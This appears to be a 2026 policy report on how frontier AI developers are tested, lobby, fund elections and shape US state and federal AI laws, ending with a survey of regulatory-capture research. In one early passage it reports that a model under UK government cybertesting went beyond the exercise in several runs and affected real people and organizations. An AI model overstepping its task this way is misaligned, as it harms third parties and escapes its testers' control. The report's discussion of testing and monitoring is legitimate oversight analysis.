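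### What government testers can see

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, but companies have given it unusually good access. In tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the institute used a version without the safeguards against hacking included in Anthropic's general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. Government testers can evidently make the same sort of mistake as developers, but the institute published a report on the incident and has since changed the practice.

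The main US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It has had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a broader voluntary framework, which officials discussed with the leading companies at the White House in early August. Companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the threshold for inclusion is classified, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework itself is also private and that smaller developers are unhappy about this. Companies that weren't part of the White House discussions may not know whether the framework covers their next models.

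Testing that starts a month before release starts late, and it doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Short tests can also fail to find the limits of what a model can do. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic to conclude that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

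More access is possible. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored the models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Neither the American nor the British government has a general legal right to the same access.

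### The encryption weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

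The government's first attempt to warn people went badly. On December 2 the National Security Agency, which protects sensitive US networks, called the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "a significant threat" to systems guarding sensitive information. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by Saturday an official was giving assurances that nobody needed to hoard food.

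The companies had good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knew the methods could use them long before most organizations had replaced their encryption. Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in July, but *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those didn't affect any system in use.

Still, the public has to take a lot on trust. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly," but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how prompt they were. They also consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The US government now knows more of what the companies know, but everyone else still knows far less than either. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, The Record reported, but the agency learned of it from the US government. Other countries may wonder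 how long the US government will keep such knowledge to itself, particularly since the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them.

No federal safety statute required the companies to come forward. The EU's incident deadlines probably wouldn't have applied either, since the models were unreleased and the discovery hadn't harmed anyone. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, credited cooperation and said the companies had committed in the White House accord to act responsibly.

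That cooperation worked in this case, but the companies had little to lose. The flaws were in mathematics that others had developed decades ago, and finding them made the models look impressive. A company that discovers something dangerous about its own model may face a delayed release, lawsuits and a lower share price if it tells the government. According to the California attorney general, OpenAI didn't tell the public about most of its own testing incidents.

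## What developers spend and ask for, and what the laws say

Frontier developers also lobby and publish proposals for laws, and their executives and investors pay for election advertising. Anthropic has asked for a federal power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI has asked for federal tests that couldn't block any model, and Meta has asked for no review before release. The state laws that have passed are closer to what the companies already did than to what the strictest bills would have required. The industry's largest federal request, a law overriding state AI rules, has failed so far.

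### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report what they spend each quarter. In the first half of 2026, Meta spent more than twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.3 million | $2.7 million |
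| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.9 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and most of the second-quarter figures come from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*. The rest are derived from the half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

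From July to September, Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight calculates in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that this was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

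Published counts of lobbying spending don't always agree. POGO's growth rate implies that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million in the second quarter, but *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had spent more than Nvidia, even though Anthropic's total was less than $2 million. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

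These sums are growing quickly but are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent less on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than it spends on an hour of computing power at its third-quarter rate. The figures leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed the safety laws.

The totals also don't show what a company wants. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and earlier in the year it was also fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Google and Microsoft lobbied on trade and taxes as well as AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." That describes Meta's spending fairly well, but not Anthropic's or a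 large part of the money spent on the 2026 elections.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. There are two main networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

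Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. The Center wants to limit big political donations, and its total adds together donors who were paying to defeat each other's candidates. It is more useful to separate them:

- **Investors:** Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
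- **Executives:** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among Leading the Future's biggest donors. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First.
- **Companies:** Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports. Meta has its own super PACs for state races, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million.
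- **Safety donors:** Some of Public First's supporters presumably give because they worry about AI and have no stake in a developer. Outsiders can't say how much, because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

Anthropic's condition is less of a barrier than it seems, because if its money pays for a nonprofit's rent and researchers, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections. Anthropic also has close ties to the safety groups. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found Public First, runs ARI, the group that criticized the leading developers for weakening their safety commitments. In his June 2026 essay on regulation, Amodei thanks Carson for comments on a draft. ARI's criticism of Anthropic suggests that such ties don't determine what a group says, but they make it harder to treat Anthropic and the safety groups as independent of each other.

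### The New York primary and the November results

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

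Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group may not have gained a vote against regulation. Public First, which backed Bores, spent nearly twice as much. Bores might have lost by more without its help, or the amount of money spent on the race might have put voters off.

AI super PACs then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost, Stan reports, citing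 Fortune's tally. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

He may be right, but wins and losses can't show it. Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates in safe seats who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help. About 19 will win, and the super PAC can advertise a 95% success rate even if it changed nothing. Now suppose it spends heavily on ten close races and raises each candidate's chances from 40% to 50%. About half will probably still lose, even though the spending helped. In 2026, Republicans in close races may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

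Some effects of the money don't show up in election results. A legislator in another state who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, while another might notice that sponsoring such a bill attracted $15 million in support.

### Three proposals for a federal law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. All three would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and accept some outside checks. They differ on who does the checking and what happens when a model fails.

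| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Developer's own tests, reviewed by an independent evaluator | Government tests before release, plus outside audits and assessments | Developer's own tests, plus annual audits of procedure |
| **Power to block a release** | Yes, with several possible limits | No | None stated; developers attest that they followed their frameworks |
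| **Liability** | Compliance gives no protection from state-law claims | No "blanket safe harbors" | Not addressed for frontier models |
| **State laws** | Keep them unless federal law is at least as strong | Preempt those on frontier safety | Federal government leads on national security |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the main testing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose testing is currently voluntary. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. That would protect developers from a slow agency, but it would also let Congress make the requirement almost meaningless by underfunding CAISI.

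Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) relies more on independent evaluators, who would see a company's unredacted risk reports and most capable models, then publish their own view of the risks. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. The risk reports would cover internal models if these were substantially riskier than the released ones.

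Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, much like the body that oversees American stockbrokers. It points out that such a regulator could pay market salaries and adapt faster than a government department. But at first its audits would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. Auditors would work from standard sets of documents, the company could respond before the audit became final, and the report would stay confidential. An auditor limited in this way would probably never have seen the unpublished examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Google wants audits against common safety standards once those exist.

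### Whether the government could block a model

The biggest difference between the plans is that Anthropic asks for a power to block releases. Amodei makes the case for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have wasted effort on minor risks and missed important ones. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing. He now thinks that models such as Mythos Preview have made the risks clear enough for binding rules, and compares frontier models with airplanes, which need government approval before they carry passengers.

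The analogy with aviation is only partly convincing. Aviation regulators have decades of crash investigations and engineering standards, while tests for whether a model would try to escape human control are much less developed, as Cotra's criticism of AI "auditing" suggests. Amodei's own argument about 2023 still applies to some extent to the newer risks, but is weaker for hacking, where testers can measure what a model does.

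Anthropic's framework is also more cautious than the essay. It lists the power to block among "possible approaches," separately from its firm recommendations, and says that policymakers could begin with something lighter. Under one option, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk. If a competent evaluator found a model safe, the agency could not stop its release, even if the agency's own experts disagreed. Anthropic included such limits partly to prevent officials from punishing companies for political reasons, which it has more cause than most to worry about after its fight with the Pentagon.

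OpenAI's plan would let CAISI recommend changes to a model but leave the decision to the developer. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and say how it had responded. If it released a model against CAISI's advice, its critics and anyone who later sued it would have useful evidence, so the liability rules matter more in the plan than they first seem to.

OpenAI's position on liability has changed. In March 2025 it proposed liability protections, including freedom from state rules on frontier models, for companies that volunteered for federal review (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited lawsuits over catastrophes such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's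 *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). In June OpenAI rejected "blanket" safe harbors in its blueprint, which leaves room for narrower ones. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal law should not even create a presumption against liability under state law.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, complains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that most of what OpenAI's system needs to work doesn't exist yet, and that OpenAI leaves policymakers to build much of it. The same is true of Anthropic's evaluators and Google's private regulator. This matters more for OpenAI because it also asks Congress to displace state laws. If preemption took effect while CAISI was still hiring, neither the states nor the federal government would be checking much in the meantime. OpenAI says preemption should come with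 a comprehensive framework in place, but doesn't say that CAISI must be operating first.

### Other companies and changes of mind

Meta and Microsoft differ most in what they ask for. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg rejects government review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead with even a month's delay. He offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Microsoft proposed government licenses for highly capable models in 2023. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares all five companies and notes that Meta doesn't mention outside audits.

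Zuckerberg's offer has the advantage of letting officials see a model earlier than a test 30 days before release would. However, a partly trained model may not yet have the abilities officials are looking for, and his plan would give them no formal say once those abilities appeared.

OpenAI changed its position the most during 2026. In July its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, warned against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. By September he was calling for mandatory national rules and endorsing four more California bills, including two on independent safety assessments and AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in probably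 contributed too.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

State laws are the best place to compare what the companies asked for with what they got. The first major attempt, California's SB 1047, was also the strictest. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

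OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. According to The Verge Today, OpenAI argued in a letter to the legislature that the bill would hamper growth and American leadership. Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had occurred.

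In August 2024 Wiener removed the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. He said publicly that some of these changes responded to Anthropic. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the company made specific requests in writing and Wiener then brought the bill closer to them, though not on every point.

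Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Amodei now says he had "mixed feelings," which is closer to the letter than some accounts that say Anthropic backed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but their influence on the veto is harder to establish than Anthropic's influence on the bill's text, because venture capitalists, some academics and several California Democrats in Congress had also urged Newsom to reject it.

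### SB 53, California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and independent scrutiny. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first one. Large frontier developers in California now have to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
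- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models
- protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks

Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The state gained no power to block a release.

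In September 2025, legislators made the biggest late change to the bill by removing a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030. Technology companies had fought similar requirements elsewhere, but the public record doesn't show who persuaded the legislators to remove this one. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8.

Lehane now includes SB 53 in a list of laws that OpenAI "has supported." That seems to overstate OpenAI's support, since TechCrunch reported when Newsom signed the bill that Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against it. In August 2025, OpenAI also published a letter to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards. The final law includes a much narrower version, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

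### RAISE, New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. As passed, the act prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

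Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated major changes to New York's RAISE Act before signing it in December. The final version dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copied much of its structure from SB 53. It kept the 72-hour deadline and added a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The technology industry had lobbied Hochul to weaken the bill, and she moved the text closer to what the industry wanted. But California had given her an obvious model by then, and she may have wanted matching rules even without the lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result, while still asking for a federal law. Google's position is less well documented. It says in its paper that it has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reporting, but doesn't name them.

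RAISE also shows that an executive's donations may not match the company's stated position. OpenAI says it supported the act, but its president was one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, the network that spent $8.1 million against Bores, the act's co-author. The network had named Bores as its first target in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the act. Legislators might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's statement or its president's donations reflected the company's real view.

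### SB 315, and the return of audits

Like the California and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish a safety framework and their risk assessments, and to report serious incidents. It also requires the audits that California dropped, and is the only one of the three to do so, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Lehane describes SB 315's contribution as independent verification of what developers disclose.

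Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, and both claim some credit for the spread of such laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three laws. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes Lehane persuading Democratic states to pass matching laws in place of the federal law that Congress hadn't passed, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism." Neither Amodei nor Lehane says who asked for the audit requirement, so it is hard to tell whether the companies pushed Illinois to require audits or accepted a requirement its legislators already wanted.

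OpenAI benefits from matching state laws because one set of rules is cheaper to obey than several, and because Congress can more easily copy a standard that large states already share. OpenAI's support for such laws also discourages states from going further than their neighbors, and in July Lehane warned states to keep to the core elements.

The overall pattern suits the companies fairly well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Lobbying may have killed the strict bills, but legislators may also have preferred rules they knew companies could follow, or companies may have stopped fighting bills that would burden them little. The clearest case of a company changing a bill's text is the removal of the state agency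 from SB 1047, but that bill didn't become law.

The laws go beyond industry practice in a few places. Companies now risk a fine if they miss a deadline for reporting an incident or misrepresent their compliance with their frameworks, and Illinois requires them to have an auditor. But none of the three states adopted the ban on unreasonably risky releases that was in both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

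### The campaign for preemption

Companies that dislike state laws could block them more efficiently through Congress than by fighting them one at a time. When OpenAI made its March 2025 proposal, Lehane said that part of the incentive for voluntary federal testing should be not having "to go through the state stuff," according to Insurance Journal.

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax-and-spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve the moratorium. Amodei called it "too blunt" in a New York Times article. State officials from both parties also objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt that autumn to add preemption of state AI laws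 to the annual defense bill also failed.

Then, in December 2025, President Trump ordered court challenges to state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* points out that Congress would have to act for his "minimally burdensome" national policy to outlast his presidency. The order also asked for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. According to Mollenkamp's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*, the proposal called for broad preemption, no new AI regulator and no "open-ended liability" for AI companies.

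This still asked states to give up a lot for very little federal regulation. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent months dismissing warnings about national security risks from AI, but that its position shifted remarkably after Mythos Preview was announced in April. Supporters of preemption then began to offer more in exchange.

The most serious offer was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, leaving states more room to regulate how people use AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Lehane praised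 many of the draft's provisions.

Bullock called the proposal the best federal safety framework yet, but thought its broad preemption of state law would make it harmful overall unless Congress changed it. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons would double ten times in the three years before states could respond to a danger that the federal law had missed.

Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that 50 different testing regimes would cost more without necessarily making it safer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, says that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." But the three main state laws on frontier safety are very similar so far. The argument would be stronger if states imposed incompatible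 tests or contradictory release rules.

By early December 2026, preemption had lost ground even in Congress. None of the three leading bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One is a revised proposal from Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft. Leading the Future still wants a single set of national rules, and OpenAI still prefers one for frontier safety. But supporters of preemption will probably have to offer the states much stricter federal rules than they themselves were willing to accept in 2025.

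## When influence becomes regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Frontier developers face two versions of this accusation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says that Anthropic uses warnings about catastrophe to get rules that would burden its rivals. Other critics say that the industry keeps the rules weak. A company's support for a law is not enough to prove either accusation.

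### Stigler's theory

The modern idea of regulatory capture comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit," and rejected the view that governments regulate only to correct market failures. The article is now the standard reference on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in it.

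Stigler's explanation, according to ProMarket (2021), was that a small group of producers can organize more easily than a large number of scattered consumers. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 100 million customers, and five companies split the money equally. Each company gains $20 million a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying. Few customers would spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, and most would never hear of the rule.

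Stigler also thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that this method is unreliable because every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In AI, a safety law will nearly always suit whichever developer already does what the law requires.

Another economist, Sam Peltzman, defends a less sweeping version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Drug companies must prove to the US government that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. Rules like these can benefit the public overall and still reduce competition.

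### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. In their definition, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what policy would serve the public interest, in terms specific enough that others could show them to be wrong
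2. show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
3. show that the industry was trying to cause the move, and that its efforts plausibly produced an appreciable part of it

Accusers most often skip the third step. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision of the railroads, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal. He also expected it to lean further towards the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture ever since. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected. They think the agency that once controlled entry into the American airline business comes closest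 to a proven case, but even there they find the evidence that the airlines caused the policy elusive.

The first step is especially hard for AI. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means shifting policy away from a statute's purpose. This could work in Europe, where a critic can compare the code of practice for general-purpose AI with the AI Act it is supposed to carry out. It doesn't help much in the United States, because no federal safety statute covers frontier developers.

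Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public after costs. If lobbying reduces this to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, and the rule is still worth keeping and trying to repair. If the rule instead costs the public $20 million a year more than it is worth, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one.

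Stigler was mainly concerned with companies that obtain rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that in the more plausible cases of recent decades, companies instead made regulation weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. They call this corrosive capture. In one of their examples, preemption, two federal banking regulators declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised.

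### Lobbying, expertise, agreement and corruption

Suppose a state legislature plans to make developers report serious incidents within three days. If one developer's staff meet legislators and ask for thirty days instead, that is lobbying, which may achieve nothing.

If a developer's engineers show that incidents usually can't be explained within three days, legislators might require a brief notice within three days and a full report within thirty. The developer's expertise has then improved the law for the public. If the legislators had settled on thirty days before hearing from the developer, its endorsement shows agreement rather than influence.

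If the developer instead secretly pays the committee chair for the extra time, that is corruption, even if the deadline never changes or thirty days turns out to be the better rule.

The change starts to look like capture if three days would have protected people better and the legislature would have kept that deadline had the developer not persuaded it to switch. This can happen without anyone breaking the law or lying. The legislators may sincerely have come to see the matter as the company does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that the change harmed the public and that the company set out to bring the change about. Their definition also requires that this happen "consistently or repeatedly", so one bad deadline isn't enough.

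### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the law. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle sees the same problem in AI regulation.

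The pattern explains why sincere campaigners and self-interested companies often support the same rule, but it isn't evidence of whether the rule is good. Sunday closing laws could have reduced drunken violence even if bootleggers profited from them.

The two groups are easier to tell apart by the details of the rules they want. A Baptist would support police raids on the bootleggers too. In AI, someone who mainly fears catastrophe should want rules that cover a developer's internal models and let outsiders contradict its claims, but exempt harmless small models. A developer that mainly wants protection from competitors should prefer rules that impose fixed costs on everyone and bring little scrutiny of its own work. By this standard, Anthropic's 2026 proposals look more like the Baptists', since they would let independent evaluators see its unredacted risk reports and could give the government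 power to block its releases.

Rules on open-weight models are harder to judge. A rule that made developers keep control of their models after release would suit Anthropic, which doesn't publish its weights, and hurt competitors that do. But people who worry about misuse have good reasons to want such a rule, so Anthropic's support for one would reveal little about its motives.

Opponents of regulation have their own bootleggers and Baptists. Some people oppose AI rules because they value the freedom to experiment or distrust concentrated power, and investors in AI companies make money if these people win the argument.

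### What experts told researchers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with people who follow AI policy closely. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and the researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

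| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to executives and technical experts | 7 |
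| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

One interviewee thought companies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation by publishing their own safety policies. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers hadn't yet made their products profitable, which was a reasonable argument in early 2024 but no longer is. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is a stronger argument now than it was then.

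The interviews are good evidence of what informed people were worried about, but much weaker evidence of what companies achieved, since interviewees could call a channel important without showing that it had changed a policy. The interviewees also weren't a random sample, and the list they saw may have prompted some answers. Most of them didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They named 14 goals for regulating AI, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than seven interviews. People who disagree this much about the purpose of regulation will also disagree about whether companies have turned it away from that purpose.

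### Capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles during their own reading. The other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

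They counted 249 instances, 79 in the first group and 170 in the second. The most common mechanisms involved shaping how people talk about AI or evading existing laws. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

Most of the 249 instances that Birhane and colleagues summarize as "cases fitting capture patterns" would be at best attempts at capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Their list includes hyping a technology and disregarding copyright law, and a company that breaks a law hasn't changed it. Readers could therefore mistake 249 for the number of captured policies.

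The counts also depended heavily on which articles the researchers read and who labeled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that experts had picked and 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people labeled each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen different labels.

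Birhane and colleagues say that their results don't cover how these mechanisms affect regulation, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The article counts can't support that conclusion, though the list could help investigators decide where to look.

### Evidence in public comments

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them. One theory of capture is that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information issued by ten agencies. After dropping duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and some others, they had 2,664 left, and they used language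 models to extract the sources each one cited.
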